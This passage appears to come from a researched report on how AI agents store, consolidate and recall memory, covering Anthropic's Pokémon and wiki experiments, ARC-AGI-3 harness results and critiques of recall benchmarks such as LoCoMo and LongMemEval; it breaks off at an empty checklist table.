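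The agent with the database problem could store information in every layer. The transcript would contain the error messages and the command that finally worked, and a note would contain the rule. A wiki page about testing would link the rule to others about the same project, and the injected context might include one line pointing to that page. During consolidation, the model corrects notes, merges duplicates, links pages and chooses what to inject.

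The transcripts make it possible to correct mistaken notes. A note contains the agent's conclusion, while the transcript contains the observations that led to it. If the agent keeps only the notes, a later reviewer can find contradictions between them but often can't tell which note is right.

### What is worth writing down

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Anthropic regards a memory as a prediction, because saving a rule implies that the agent expects to need it again. One can write this as a rough test. A note is worth keeping if

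pR > C

where p is the chance that a later run will need the information, R is the cost of finding it out again, and C is the cost of storing, reading and updating the note. The database rule passes easily, because rediscovering it took an hour and reading it takes a second. The current contents of a file fail, because the agent can open the file at any time and the note will be wrong after the next edit.

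Anthropic's comparison of two models playing the video game Pokémon Red illustrates both cases. Players progress by winning badges, and the models had a folder where they could save notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), an account in Hungarian, gives the results after about 10,000 steps:

| Model | Files | Characters of notes | Badges |
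|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | Nearly 1 million | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | About 43,000 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often made a separate file for each battle, object or character. These notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time maintaining them. At one point, it created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move in the game. At four characters per token, its notes came to almost 250,000 tokens, too many to fit in a 200,000-token context window. Fable 5 kept about 11,000 tokens of notes. It recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not its money or its position on the map, which it could read from the screen.

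The comparison does not prove that short notes cause better play. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that it has one run per model. Fable 5 is also much newer than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have won more badges regardless of their notes. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence that the notes did harm, although those steps are a tiny part of the run.

The result can be reconciled with Zhang, Hu and colleagues' case for long notes if the contents of the notes matter more than their length. ACE's entries are mostly strategies and common mistakes, which still apply in later tasks, while many of Sonnet 3.7's files described a situation that changed as it played.

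Newer models may also need less guidance on what to save. Qubit reports that the more advanced Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that older models sometimes needed explicit instructions to read their notes and test their assumptions.

### How one wrong note causes repeated errors

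In another Pokémon experiment, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, is beside the entrance. Players can jump down a nearby ledge but cannot climb back up, so anyone who jumps lands on the road they came from.

Claude wrongly recorded that the Pokémon Center was on the eastern side of the mountain. So whenever it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the caves and set off in the wrong direction. It fell from the same ledge three times. After the third fall, it walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, its destination on the far side of the mountain.

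Anthropic then ran consolidation on the same folder of notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the new note, Claude went straight back into the caves and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

These were single runs, so they can't show how often consolidation finds such errors or how often it introduces new ones. They do show how a false note can affect later decisions. Claude's first mistake was an ordinary misreading of the map, but once it was in the notes, Claude treated it as an established fact. The falls from the ledge were evidence of a problem, but they did not lead Claude to question the note.

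Unverified notes are dangerous because a saved error repeats until something corrects it. Suppose an agent draws a certain conclusion wrongly 5% of the time. If it works out the conclusion afresh in each of 100 sessions, it will be wrong in about five of them. If it works it out once and saves the answer, it has a 95% chance of being right in every session and a 5% chance of being wrong in all 100. The average number of errors is the same, but saving makes checking much more valuable. A single review that caught nine out of ten false notes would reduce the average from five errors to half an error across all 100 sessions.

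A note can also become false after the agent writes it. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed during the test. An agent that added notes but never changed or removed them scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent without notes has to look up the current facts or admit that it doesn't have them.

Checking every note against the logs would take a lot of computation. Qubit reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest checking a note more often if it is likely to go out of date or if the agent uses it frequently. The injected context needs the most care, because an error there affects every session. An agent can make checking easier by recording where each note came from and whether it has tested the claim. Without the label in "The Center is east of the mountain (guess from the map)", the agent might later treat the guess as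 fact.

### Building a wiki from company documents

Consolidation can also organise material that the agent did not produce. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The documents totalled about 420 million tokens, far more than a million-token context window can hold. Agents using Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised a wiki about them over 128 consecutive sessions.

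To measure the wiki's quality, the researchers used 25 questions with a list of criteria for a good answer. Using only the wiki, the model met 13% of the criteria at an early stage and 48% after all 128 sessions. Qubit gives these results for the different sources of information:

| What the model could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Finished wiki | 48% |
| Search of the original documents | 53% |
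| Both | 61% |

IT之家 gives the middle figure as 54%. Either way, the wiki did slightly worse than ordinary search when the model could use only one of them. Combining the two improved the score and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. With only 25 questions, the eight-point gain equals about two more fully answered questions, so the real benefit could be larger or close to zero.

Writing the wiki may have used more tokens than the wiki will save. If the agents read each document once, they used 420 million tokens on reading alone. At a saving of 20,000 tokens per question, it would take 21,000 questions to make up for that. The agents may have read only part of the collection, but they also used tokens on writing and revision. A company whose staff ask hundreds of questions a day could still see a net saving, at least until the documents change.

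The wiki helped more in a test on documents about company mergers. The questions required facts from several documents, and the model met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone, Lorica reports. This is unsurprising, since a page that already gathers the facts about a deal saves the model several searches, any of which might fail. According to PyTorchKR, the wiki brought no clear benefit where a search for a single document could answer most questions. Lorica adds that such structures can grow larger than the documents they summarise.

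### Several agents writing at once

Agents can also lose knowledge when they share notes. Anthropic had several agents analyse contracts and record what they found in one shared table. The finished table contained only 41 of the 57 facts the task required. When Anthropic had the agents rebuild it with a separate page for each contract and exact quotations of the terms, it contained all 57.

The likely cause is what programmers call a lost update. Suppose agents A and B both read a table with ten rows. A adds a row about payment dates and saves all 11 rows. B, still working from the ten-row version, adds a row about termination and saves its 11 rows over A's. The row about payment dates is lost, and neither agent receives an error.

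Separate pages prevent this as long as only one agent works on each contract. But the rebuild changed two things at once, and the agents may have left out some of the missing facts when they paraphrased, which exact quotation would prevent. The reported totals come from a single task and do not separate the two causes.

Databases have long prevented lost updates by giving each record a version number and rejecting a change if someone else has altered the record in the meantime. File-based memory can get part of this protection from commands such as Anthropic's str_replace, which edit one passage instead of saving the whole file. Two agents could then safely edit different rows if the harness runs their commands one at a time.

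## What can agents do with managed memory that they could not do without it?

With managed memory, agents can finish tasks that would otherwise overflow the context window, continue a project in a new session, and learn an unfamiliar game without working out its rules again at every move. The best evidence comes from comparisons in which the model stays the same and only its memory changes, but few published comparisons meet that standard. Some of the largest gains were reported by companies testing their own products.

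### Anthropic's tests of context editing

In September 2025, Anthropic released its memory tool together with context editing (its term for tool-result clearing). Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline on an internal set of multi-step search tasks, and that adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web-search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up.

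The 29% and 39% are relative gains, and Anthropic did not publish the baseline score. If performance means the share of tasks solved, the same percentages could describe very different agents:

| Baseline | With context editing | With the memory tool as well | Fall in failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.8% | 27.8% | 10% |
| 60% | 77.4% | 83.4% | 59% |

The first agent still fails most of the time, while the second has become fairly dependable. The memory tool adds 2 percentage points to the first agent's success rate and 6 to the second's. Relative gains also don't show how many tasks were tested, so the difference between 29% and 39% could be due to chance.

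The token saving is also hard to interpret. An agent that runs out of context space halfway uses fewer tokens than one that finishes, and Anthropic does not explain which runs it compared. The more important result is that agents could complete some tasks that were impossible without managed memory.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn a game by playing it. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* for the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes AI benchmarks. Each game is a turn-based puzzle with several levels and no instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs on each level compared with the median for human testers who completed that level.

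Memory matters here because later levels reuse rules from earlier ones. An agent that works out a rule at move 20 but has lost it by move 200 must use more actions to rediscover it.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games, which it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses:

- **The Standard harness** gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward visible notes that it chooses to keep.
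- **The Provider Adapter harness** uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations.

Both harnesses therefore provide some memory. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but the two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a comparison at equal effort:

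| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little in the Standard harness. But the gap between the harnesses, which ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort, is much too large and consistent to be due to chance.

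ARC Prize did not test retained reasoning and compaction separately. In the top row of the table, the gap is more than 60 points. If Astra produces little or no private reasoning at that setting, the harness has little to preserve, so some other part of the Provider Adapter, probably the way it keeps the conversation history, must account for much of the gap.

Astra took some care with its visible notes in the Standard harness. For one of the games, it invented a shorthand for planned changes to coloured mechanisms, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

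According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now labels and reports the two scores separately. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a narrow format.

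TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many press reports, including one of its own, missed this distinction. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness.

### The same settings with an earlier model

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The model also produced a sixth as many output tokens with these two features on. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

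In the official harness, Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind those moves. It spent a long time on each move because it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI's version changed this limit to 175,000 tokens. A token of ordinary text usually covers several characters, so this could have given the model a much larger window. OpenAI considers the effect small because most of the text was game grids, in which each character is about one token.

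A more serious complication is that OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. Removing it puts them in an unfamiliar situation, so part of the gain may come from restoring their training conditions. A model trained to work from its own written notes might lose much less in the official harness.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is a good reason to keep the Standard harness for ranking models, but it doesn't make the Standard score a good estimate of how well the same model will perform for customers in OpenAI's products, which use both settings.

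### Continual Harness

Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools while it plays, without changing the model's weights. The agent maintains a prompt with its current strategy, a memory of facts and possible rules, a set of skills written as Python programs, and sub-agents for particular subtasks. A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the record of play and revises all of these after each completed level, after each lost game, and at regular intervals. Each memory entry has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a repeatedly confirmed rule).

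Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and cost $774. Hermes, another agent that can save memories and skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Hermes rarely used its memory. Of its 18,717 tool calls, 86% ran code and only about 13 (0.07%) saved a skill or a memory. It kept rewriting similar search programs and losing them. In Continual Harness, saved skills produced 62% of the actions.

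But the two agents had different stopping rules. Continual Harness abandoned a game once it exceeded any of three limits: five times the human number of actions on a level, 5,000 actions in total, or $100. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions, which explains part of the difference in cost. The five-times limit also distorts the comparison of efficiency. On the levels they completed, Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times the human number of actions and Hermes averaged 15.30 times, but the limit would have stopped Continual Harness before it completed any level that slowly.

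The stopping rules probably don't explain the higher score, since giving up early can only reduce the number of levels completed. Continual Harness completed 64 levels and Hermes 70. Karten and his co-workers ran each game once and did not test the system with its memory or its Refiner switched off. The 62% measures how often the agent used its skills, not how much they raised its score.

These results are also less reliable than Astra's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists them among self-reported scores on public games, which developers can study in advance. Three other systems on the list have scores between 99% and 100%. One of them, Retrodict, records every frame and accepts a rule only if it accounts for the recorded history. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, so they are not evidence that a public harness can match Astra on unseen games.

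Scores on the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder.

### Handing a software project to the next session

A software project can last for many sessions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes a harness that Anthropic designed after Claude Opus 4.5 struggled to build a complete web application from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Sometimes the agent attempted too much at once and ran out of context with the work half done, so it had to guess in the next session what had happened. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that much of the application existed, and wrongly declare the job finished.

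Anthropic's solution divides the work between two agents. An initializer agent sets up the project and a log of what the agents have done and which files they have added. In each later session, a coding agent makes a limited amount of progress and leaves a structured update for the next one.

For example, an update could read: "Login works and passes its tests. The upload button is in place, but the server does not accept files yet." The agent could then start the next session by working on the server. If it had only the code, it might see the button and assume that uploads worked.

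A version control system such as Git provides a second record by saving each set of code changes with a short description. In a new session, the agent can read the latest descriptions, compare the current code with an earlier version and undo a change that broke the application. The progress file adds information that isn't in the code, such as which approach failed and what remains to be done.

The evidence for this design mostly describes failures and remedies. Anthropic also made the agent work in smaller steps and gave it testing tools that exposed bugs it had missed in the code. These changes would probably help even within a single session, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the handover notes. The demonstration covered only web applications.

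### Keeping a record of experiments

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) separates the parts of a harness more carefully. It tests agents that repeatedly try to improve the same piece of machine-learning work. After each attempt, the agent receives a score and can save lessons in a library of skills. The agents made 100 attempts at each of ten data-science competitions from MLE-Bench and 50 attempts at each of 50 problems from KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors.

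The baseline agent had room for 32,000 tokens and kept only the most recent attempts that fitted, plus a library of lessons that it never pruned. Tam and colleagues then changed one part at a time, using three OpenAI models:

| Change to the baseline | Average gain | Range across models and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Folding: a short digest of every attempt, which the agent can reopen in full | 8.6% | 1.6% to 19.2% |
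| Compaction: one running summary of older attempts | 0.3% | −1.7% to 1.9% |
| Deleting lessons unused for five attempts in a row | 4.1% | 1.0% to 6.8% |
| Promoting useful lessons to permanent rules | 3.0% | 1.0% to 6.0% |
| Merging similar lessons | 2.2% | 0.7% to 4.5% |

Folding and compaction both used about 12,100 tokens per attempt, compared with 18,400 for the baseline. A shorter context therefore can't explain why folding did better than compaction. With folding, the agent had a record of 42 past attempts on average, whereas the baseline had about six and compaction kept no separate record of older attempts.

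The timing of the improvements supports this explanation. In the first tenth of each run, when there was little history to lose, the three methods found improvements equally often. After that, 12.0% of attempts with folding set a new best score, compared with 10.2% for the baseline and 9.7% for compaction. Folding also beat the baseline in all six combinations of model and benchmark, which would have about a 1 in 64 chance of happening if folding made no difference.

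The advantage might shrink with a larger context window. Based on the baseline's figures, each attempt took up at most 3,000 tokens, so the full record of 100 attempts would fit in a million-token window. The agent would then have to deal with context rot instead of missing history.

The library of lessons raised performance by only 2.1% over an agent with no library, and removing unused lessons helped more than creating the library did. On MLE-Bench, deletion left one model with 31 lessons instead of 312. This does not contradict Roynard's case against letting unused facts fade, because each library served a single task, and a lesson about an abandoned approach soon becomes irrelevant, unlike a fact about how a project's tests work.

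Tam and colleagues combined folding and deletion in MLEvolver. With the same model and number of attempts, it won medals in 16 of 22 competitions, compared with 13 for AIDE and 14 for OpenEvolve, two existing research agents. MLEvolver also chooses its next experiments differently from the other two, so this result is weaker evidence about memory than the one-at-a-time tests.

### Stronger models and more computation

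Some abilities require stored information, no matter how strong the model is. A stronger model cannot deduce what a user decided yesterday, although it can recover part of a project's history by reading the code. An agent that has lost the record of a failed experiment cannot know when it is about to repeat that experiment. A task that produces more text than the context window holds also requires some way to remove text or store it elsewhere.

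But a record helps little if the model cannot work out what its observations mean. ARC Prize tested OpenClaw, an agent with tools for memory and code, on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Using Claude Opus 4.7, it scored only 5.2%, according to Karten.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen greatly as models have become stronger, without any change in memory management. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. Later models from the same two companies scored far higher under ARC Prize's standard conditions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Anthropic's model in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. The effects of model strength and memory overlap, since a stronger model can also write better notes.

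The choice of model also mattered more than memory in Tam and colleagues' experiments. On MLE-Bench, where 100 represents a gold medal, the weakest model scored 70.5 with the baseline harness and 76.1 with folding, while the strongest scored 93.2 with the baseline. Reading stored lessons was optional, and the strongest model read about one every two attempts, while the weakest read six or seven per attempt. This may be why managing the library helped the weakest model most.

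More computation can partly make up for poor memory. In the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, it added less than one point, partly because the score was already close to 100%. Astra seems to have used much of its extra reasoning in the Standard harness to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

Repeated attempts, another form of computation, brought the largest gains in the research experiments. MLE-Bench scores rose by an average of 41.6 points over the first 50 attempts and by 2.9 over the next 50. Even these gains depended on a simple kind of memory, because every version of the agent kept its best solution so far and could build on it.

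## How is recall from memory tested?

Researchers test recall by giving an agent a long history, usually a set of chats, and then asking questions whose answers appear in it. Developers now report that their systems correctly answer more than 90% of the questions on the two most popular tests. These scores are less impressive than they look because the whole history often fits in a model's context window, most of the published scores come from companies that sell memory systems, and one of the tests has many mistakes in its answer key.

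### Four tests

LoCoMo (2024) tests recall with AI-generated conversations between two fictional speakers, spread over many dated sessions. The version in common use has 10 conversations and 1,540 questions, according to *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026). Some questions need one fact, some combine several, and others depend on dates or general knowledge. Graders either count the words an answer shares with the reference answer or have a language model judge whether the two agree.

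In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. They split each answer into one or more pieces of evidence and put each piece in a separate chat, where a simulated user reveals it in passing. For example, the user asks about car insurance instead of announcing that she has bought a car. They then mix these chats with unrelated ones until the history reaches about 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in the longer version. GPT-4o grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

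LongMemEval also tests whether agents can keep track of facts that change. In an invented example, a user asks in an early chat how long a parcel takes to reach her sister Ana in Porto. Months later, she asks for ideas for a housewarming present because Ana has just moved to Leeds. When the test question is "Which city does my sister live in?", an agent that finds only the first chat will answer Porto. Another 30 questions have a false premise, such as asking when the user's brother moved if she never mentioned a brother. The agent should reply that it doesn't know.

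*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds long texts to an agent in small pieces, so the agent has to decide what to store as it goes. The benchmark covers accurate retrieval, learning during the test, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting. The forgetting questions give the agent new facts that contradict old ones (*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, 2026).

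BEAM, described in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), has by far the longest histories, with conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Its 2,000 questions cover ten abilities, including resolving contradictions, and a language model grades the answers.

The table lists some of the highest scores that developers have reported. The LoCoMo scores come from a 2026 leaderboard by Mem0, and the LongMemEval scores come from memnode's *Agent Memory Benchmarks 2026* (2026). Hindsight's BEAM score comes from *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), and Mem0's BEAM score comes from Mem0 itself.

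| Test | Length of history | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000–26,000 tokens | ZeroMemory 96.1%, Zep 94.7%, Mem0 92.5% (2026) |
| LongMemEval, shorter version | 115,000 tokens | OMEGA 95.4%, Mastra 94.9% (May 2026) |
| BEAM, longest version | 10 million tokens | Hindsight 64.1% (by July 2026), Mem0 48.6% (April 2026) |

The original LongMemEval scores, from 2024, are now out of date. GPT-4o answered 60.6% of the questions correctly when given the full 115,000-token history and 87.0% when given only the relevant chats. ChatGPT's memory feature did badly even on much shorter histories, partly because it overwrote important facts as the chat continued.

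### When the model can read everything

If the whole history fits in the context window, the obvious comparison for a memory system is a model that reads all of it. On LoCoMo, that model often scores higher. Memori Labs, another memory company, measured 87.5% for the full history, 79.1% for Zep and 62.5% for Mem0.

A memory system that scores slightly lower than the full history can still be worth using because it uses far fewer tokens. In the same test, the full history took 26,031 tokens per question, compared with 3,911 for Zep and 1,764 for Mem0.

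On LongMemEval, models sometimes do better with a memory system than with the full history. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 84.2% of the questions correctly with Mastra's memory system and 60.2% with the whole history in its window. GPT-4o probably did better with the memory system because shorter inputs reduce context rot. But the 115,000-token history nearly filled GPT-4o's window, and newer models have much larger windows, so the gap may be smaller today. penfieldlabs concludes that the shorter version of LongMemEval measures how well a system manages its context window more than how well it remembers.

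BEAM's longest conversations avoid this problem for now. A history of 10 million tokens is ten times too long for a million-token window.

### The answering model and the grader

A memory score also depends on the model that writes the answers. Emergence AI's *Emergence is The New New State of the Art in Agent Memory* reports a LongMemEval test in which the models received only the relevant chats, so their memory was effectively perfect. GPT-4o scored 82.4%, and o3 scored 92.0%. Changing only the model could therefore raise a memory system's score by almost ten points.

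This makes it hard to interpret the 22-point lead over Zep that Mem0 claims on LongMemEval, 93.4% to 71.2%. Zep used GPT-4o to get its score. In its comparison, Mem0 does not name the model it used, and it acknowledges that the two companies did not test under identical conditions.

Graders make mistakes too. penfieldlabs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions and gave them to the usual grader, GPT-4o mini. The grader caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers that mentioned the right topic and none of the details. An agent that finds the right conversation but misses the fact it needs is likely to produce this kind of vague answer. Hebb Mind, an open-source memory project, scored 77.9% on LoCoMo with a lenient grader and 73.8% with a strict one.

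LoCoMo's answer key is also unreliable. penfieldlabs found 99 wrong entries, 6.4% of the total. In one, the expected answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name appears in a hidden search term that no memory system receives. A system that answered every question correctly should score about 93.6%. Any higher score, including Zep's 94.7%, must include some answers that the grader marked correct for the wrong reasons, unless the company corrected the key first.

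Some scores measure search results rather than answers. On LoCoMo, Hebb Mind reports that its top ten search results include the right session 95.75% of the time, and that it answers 77.9% of questions correctly. A reader could easily compare the wrong score with a rival's.

### The dispute between Mem0, Zep and Letta

In April 2025, Chhikara and colleagues at Mem0 claimed the best results on LoCoMo among the memory systems they tested. They reported about 68% for the graph version of their system and 66% for Zep. According to Logica Mind, another memory project, GPT-4o mini both wrote and graded the answers.

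Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* replied that Mem0 had set up Zep incorrectly. Mem0 had given both speakers the role of user, so Zep treated them as one person. Mem0 had also put dates in the message text instead of the field Zep uses for time. Zep scored 75.14% in its own test.

According to Atlan, a data-management company, Zep initially claimed a score of 84%, and a recalculation then put it at 58.44%. Zep now acknowledges an error in its original calculation. It describes its corrected lead over Mem0 as 10%, a relative figure that corresponds to less than 7 percentage points.

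Zep also criticised the test itself because LoCoMo has no questions about facts that change, and some of its questions have more than one right answer. For example, a question about when a speaker went camping has two right answers if she went in both July and August. More damagingly for both companies, a model that simply read the full conversation scored about 73% in Mem0's own paper. Mem0 scored lower, and Zep's corrected score is only two points higher.

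Letta, the company that the MemGPT researchers founded, joined the dispute in August with *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025). Letta objects that Mem0 published a score for MemGPT without explaining how it had loaded the conversations. Letta says that its own researchers could not work out how to do this without major changes to the code, and that Mem0 did not respond to requests for clarification.

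Letta put the LoCoMo conversations in ordinary files and let an agent search them. With GPT-4o mini, the agent scored 74.0%. It could search by meaning or exact text, rephrase its queries, and keep searching until it was ready to answer. For example, it could turn "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" into "Calvin motivation setbacks". Letta concludes that an agent's skill at searching matters more than the kind of store it searches.

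The result is good evidence that LoCoMo doesn't require a specialised memory system. It is weaker evidence that plain files are enough, because Letta's software automatically computed vectors for the files' contents, which gave the agent much of what a vector database provides.

The scores are also too close to show which system is best. Zep reports a margin of error of 0.17 points, which is far too small to account for chance in which questions the test includes. With 1,540 questions and a score near 75%, that chance alone gives a margin of about 2 points either way, and probably more because the questions come from only ten conversations. Zep's 75%, Letta's 74% and the full conversation's 73% are therefore practically the same.

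The companies still disagree about LoCoMo scores. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* claims 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0. Mem0's leaderboard labels Zep's score "claimed" but doesn't label Mem0's own score that way. Hebb Mind says it could not reproduce Mem0's 91.6% with Mem0's published test code.

### Fixing how much text a system can return

Such differences arise partly because some systems give the answering model much more text than others. According to Mem0, Zep's published LoCoMo scores range from 62% to 83% depending on how much it retrieves.

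Sheverev and colleagues control for this by giving every system roughly the same budget. They also replace remembering chats with a task they call context restoration, in which the system has to return enough evidence from scientific papers for a model to write a complete answer. Their first test has 66 questions about 81 papers on AI memory.

They first loaded the papers into each system and let it return as much text as it normally would. Then they repeated the questions with targets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 characters, changing only the search settings. At four characters per token, the middle target is about 7,500 tokens. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers for all the systems in the table below, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded them from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, specificity and absence of invented claims.

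| System | Normal score | Characters returned | Score with the 30,000 target | Characters returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep | 8.04 | 2,552,000 | 5.27 | 59,000 |
| Plain vector search | 7.22 | 21,000 | 7.25 | 31,000 |
| Theoria, their own system | 6.82 | 29,000 | 7.19 | 41,000 |
| Hindsight | 6.81 | 19,000 | 6.53 | 19,000 |
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 6,000 | 6.97 | 32,000 |

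Graphiti went from first place to last. Mem0 had looked weak mainly because it returned so little text. With the larger budget, it was statistically tied with plain vector search and Theoria. A model without any retrieved text scored 2.64.

Sheverev and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their claim that Graphiti's original lead came entirely from the amount of text it returned. To fit the budget, they made Graphiti return only its extracted facts and summaries, without the original papers. Its score may have fallen because it returned less text or because the exact figures and conditions were missing. A fairer test would have let it return short passages from the papers. The targets for text length were also approximate. In the budgeted test, Graphiti returned almost twice as much text as plain search and still did worse.

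More text usually helped, but not on every question. On one question, plain search with a budget of 10,000 characters found a passage about the worse of two methods, and the model confidently named that method as the better one. With 30,000 characters, the model's answer got full marks. On another question, Theoria's score fell from 9.5 to 4.5 when the budget rose from 30,000 to 50,000 characters, because the extra text came from a different paper with similar terminology.

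A second test, with 98 questions about 252 papers, showed that a simple addition can matter more than an elaborate store. Adding keyword search to plain vector search raised its score by 0.50 points at the largest budget, probably because many questions contained unusual names that tend to be hard to tell apart by their vectors. Once keyword search was added, plain search, Mem0 and Theoria all scored between 9.21 and 9.24. Preparing the papers took about a minute and a half for plain search and ten hours for Theoria.

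These tests also indicate how far to trust a grader. When people compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them, they agreed with Gemini only half the time if its scores for the two differed by less than 2 points. They agreed in all 29 cases where the scores differed by at least 4. Small differences can still be meaningful when averaged over many questions, but Sheverev and colleagues sensibly advise against using them to rank systems.

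### Using memory to act

An agent that can answer a question about the past may still fail to use the answer. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 701 tasks, each divided into linked sessions. In one kind of task, the agent buys a television and, in a later session, has to choose a stand that fits it. In another, it plans a trip for a growing group of travellers, and a new traveller asks to join Rebecca for dinner on the second day. The new request doesn't include the earlier plan, so the agent has to remember it or look it up.

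They gave one of OpenAI's small GPT-5 models several kinds of memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed:

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| Keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Vector search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 |

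External memory clearly helped on web search, where a single task could produce more than 120,000 tokens of history. On the other tasks, it made little difference or made results worse. The physics scores are the least reliable because they come from only 20 problems.

Some of the low scores have causes other than poor memory. With the full history, the agent got 58% of individual purchases right, but each shopping task has six purchases. If the errors were independent, it would get all six right only about 4% of the time. The travel tasks can't show which memory is better because they were too hard for every method. *Harness the Memory* (2026) found the same difficulty with a smaller model. He and colleagues also found cases where the agent had the necessary information but failed to use it.

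MemoryArena is closer to real work than a quiz about old chats, but it doesn't directly measure learning from experience either. Measuring that requires comparing an agent's performance on later tasks with and without its earlier experience, and the main results don't include a run without it.

An agent whose weights stay fixed needs recall for this kind of learning, because it can benefit from earlier work only if some record of that work gets back into the context window. But good recall doesn't show that the agent has learned. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval is something someone said in the conversation. A coding agent could correctly answer "Start the database" when asked what to do before the integration tests, and still spend an hour editing code the next time the tests fail because the database isn't running.

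### A checklist for memory scores

The following questions help to judge a published score. The last column applies them to the 93.4% that Mem0 reported on LongMemEval in April 2026, using its comparison with Zep.

| Question | Why it matters | Mem0's 93.4% |
|---|---|---|
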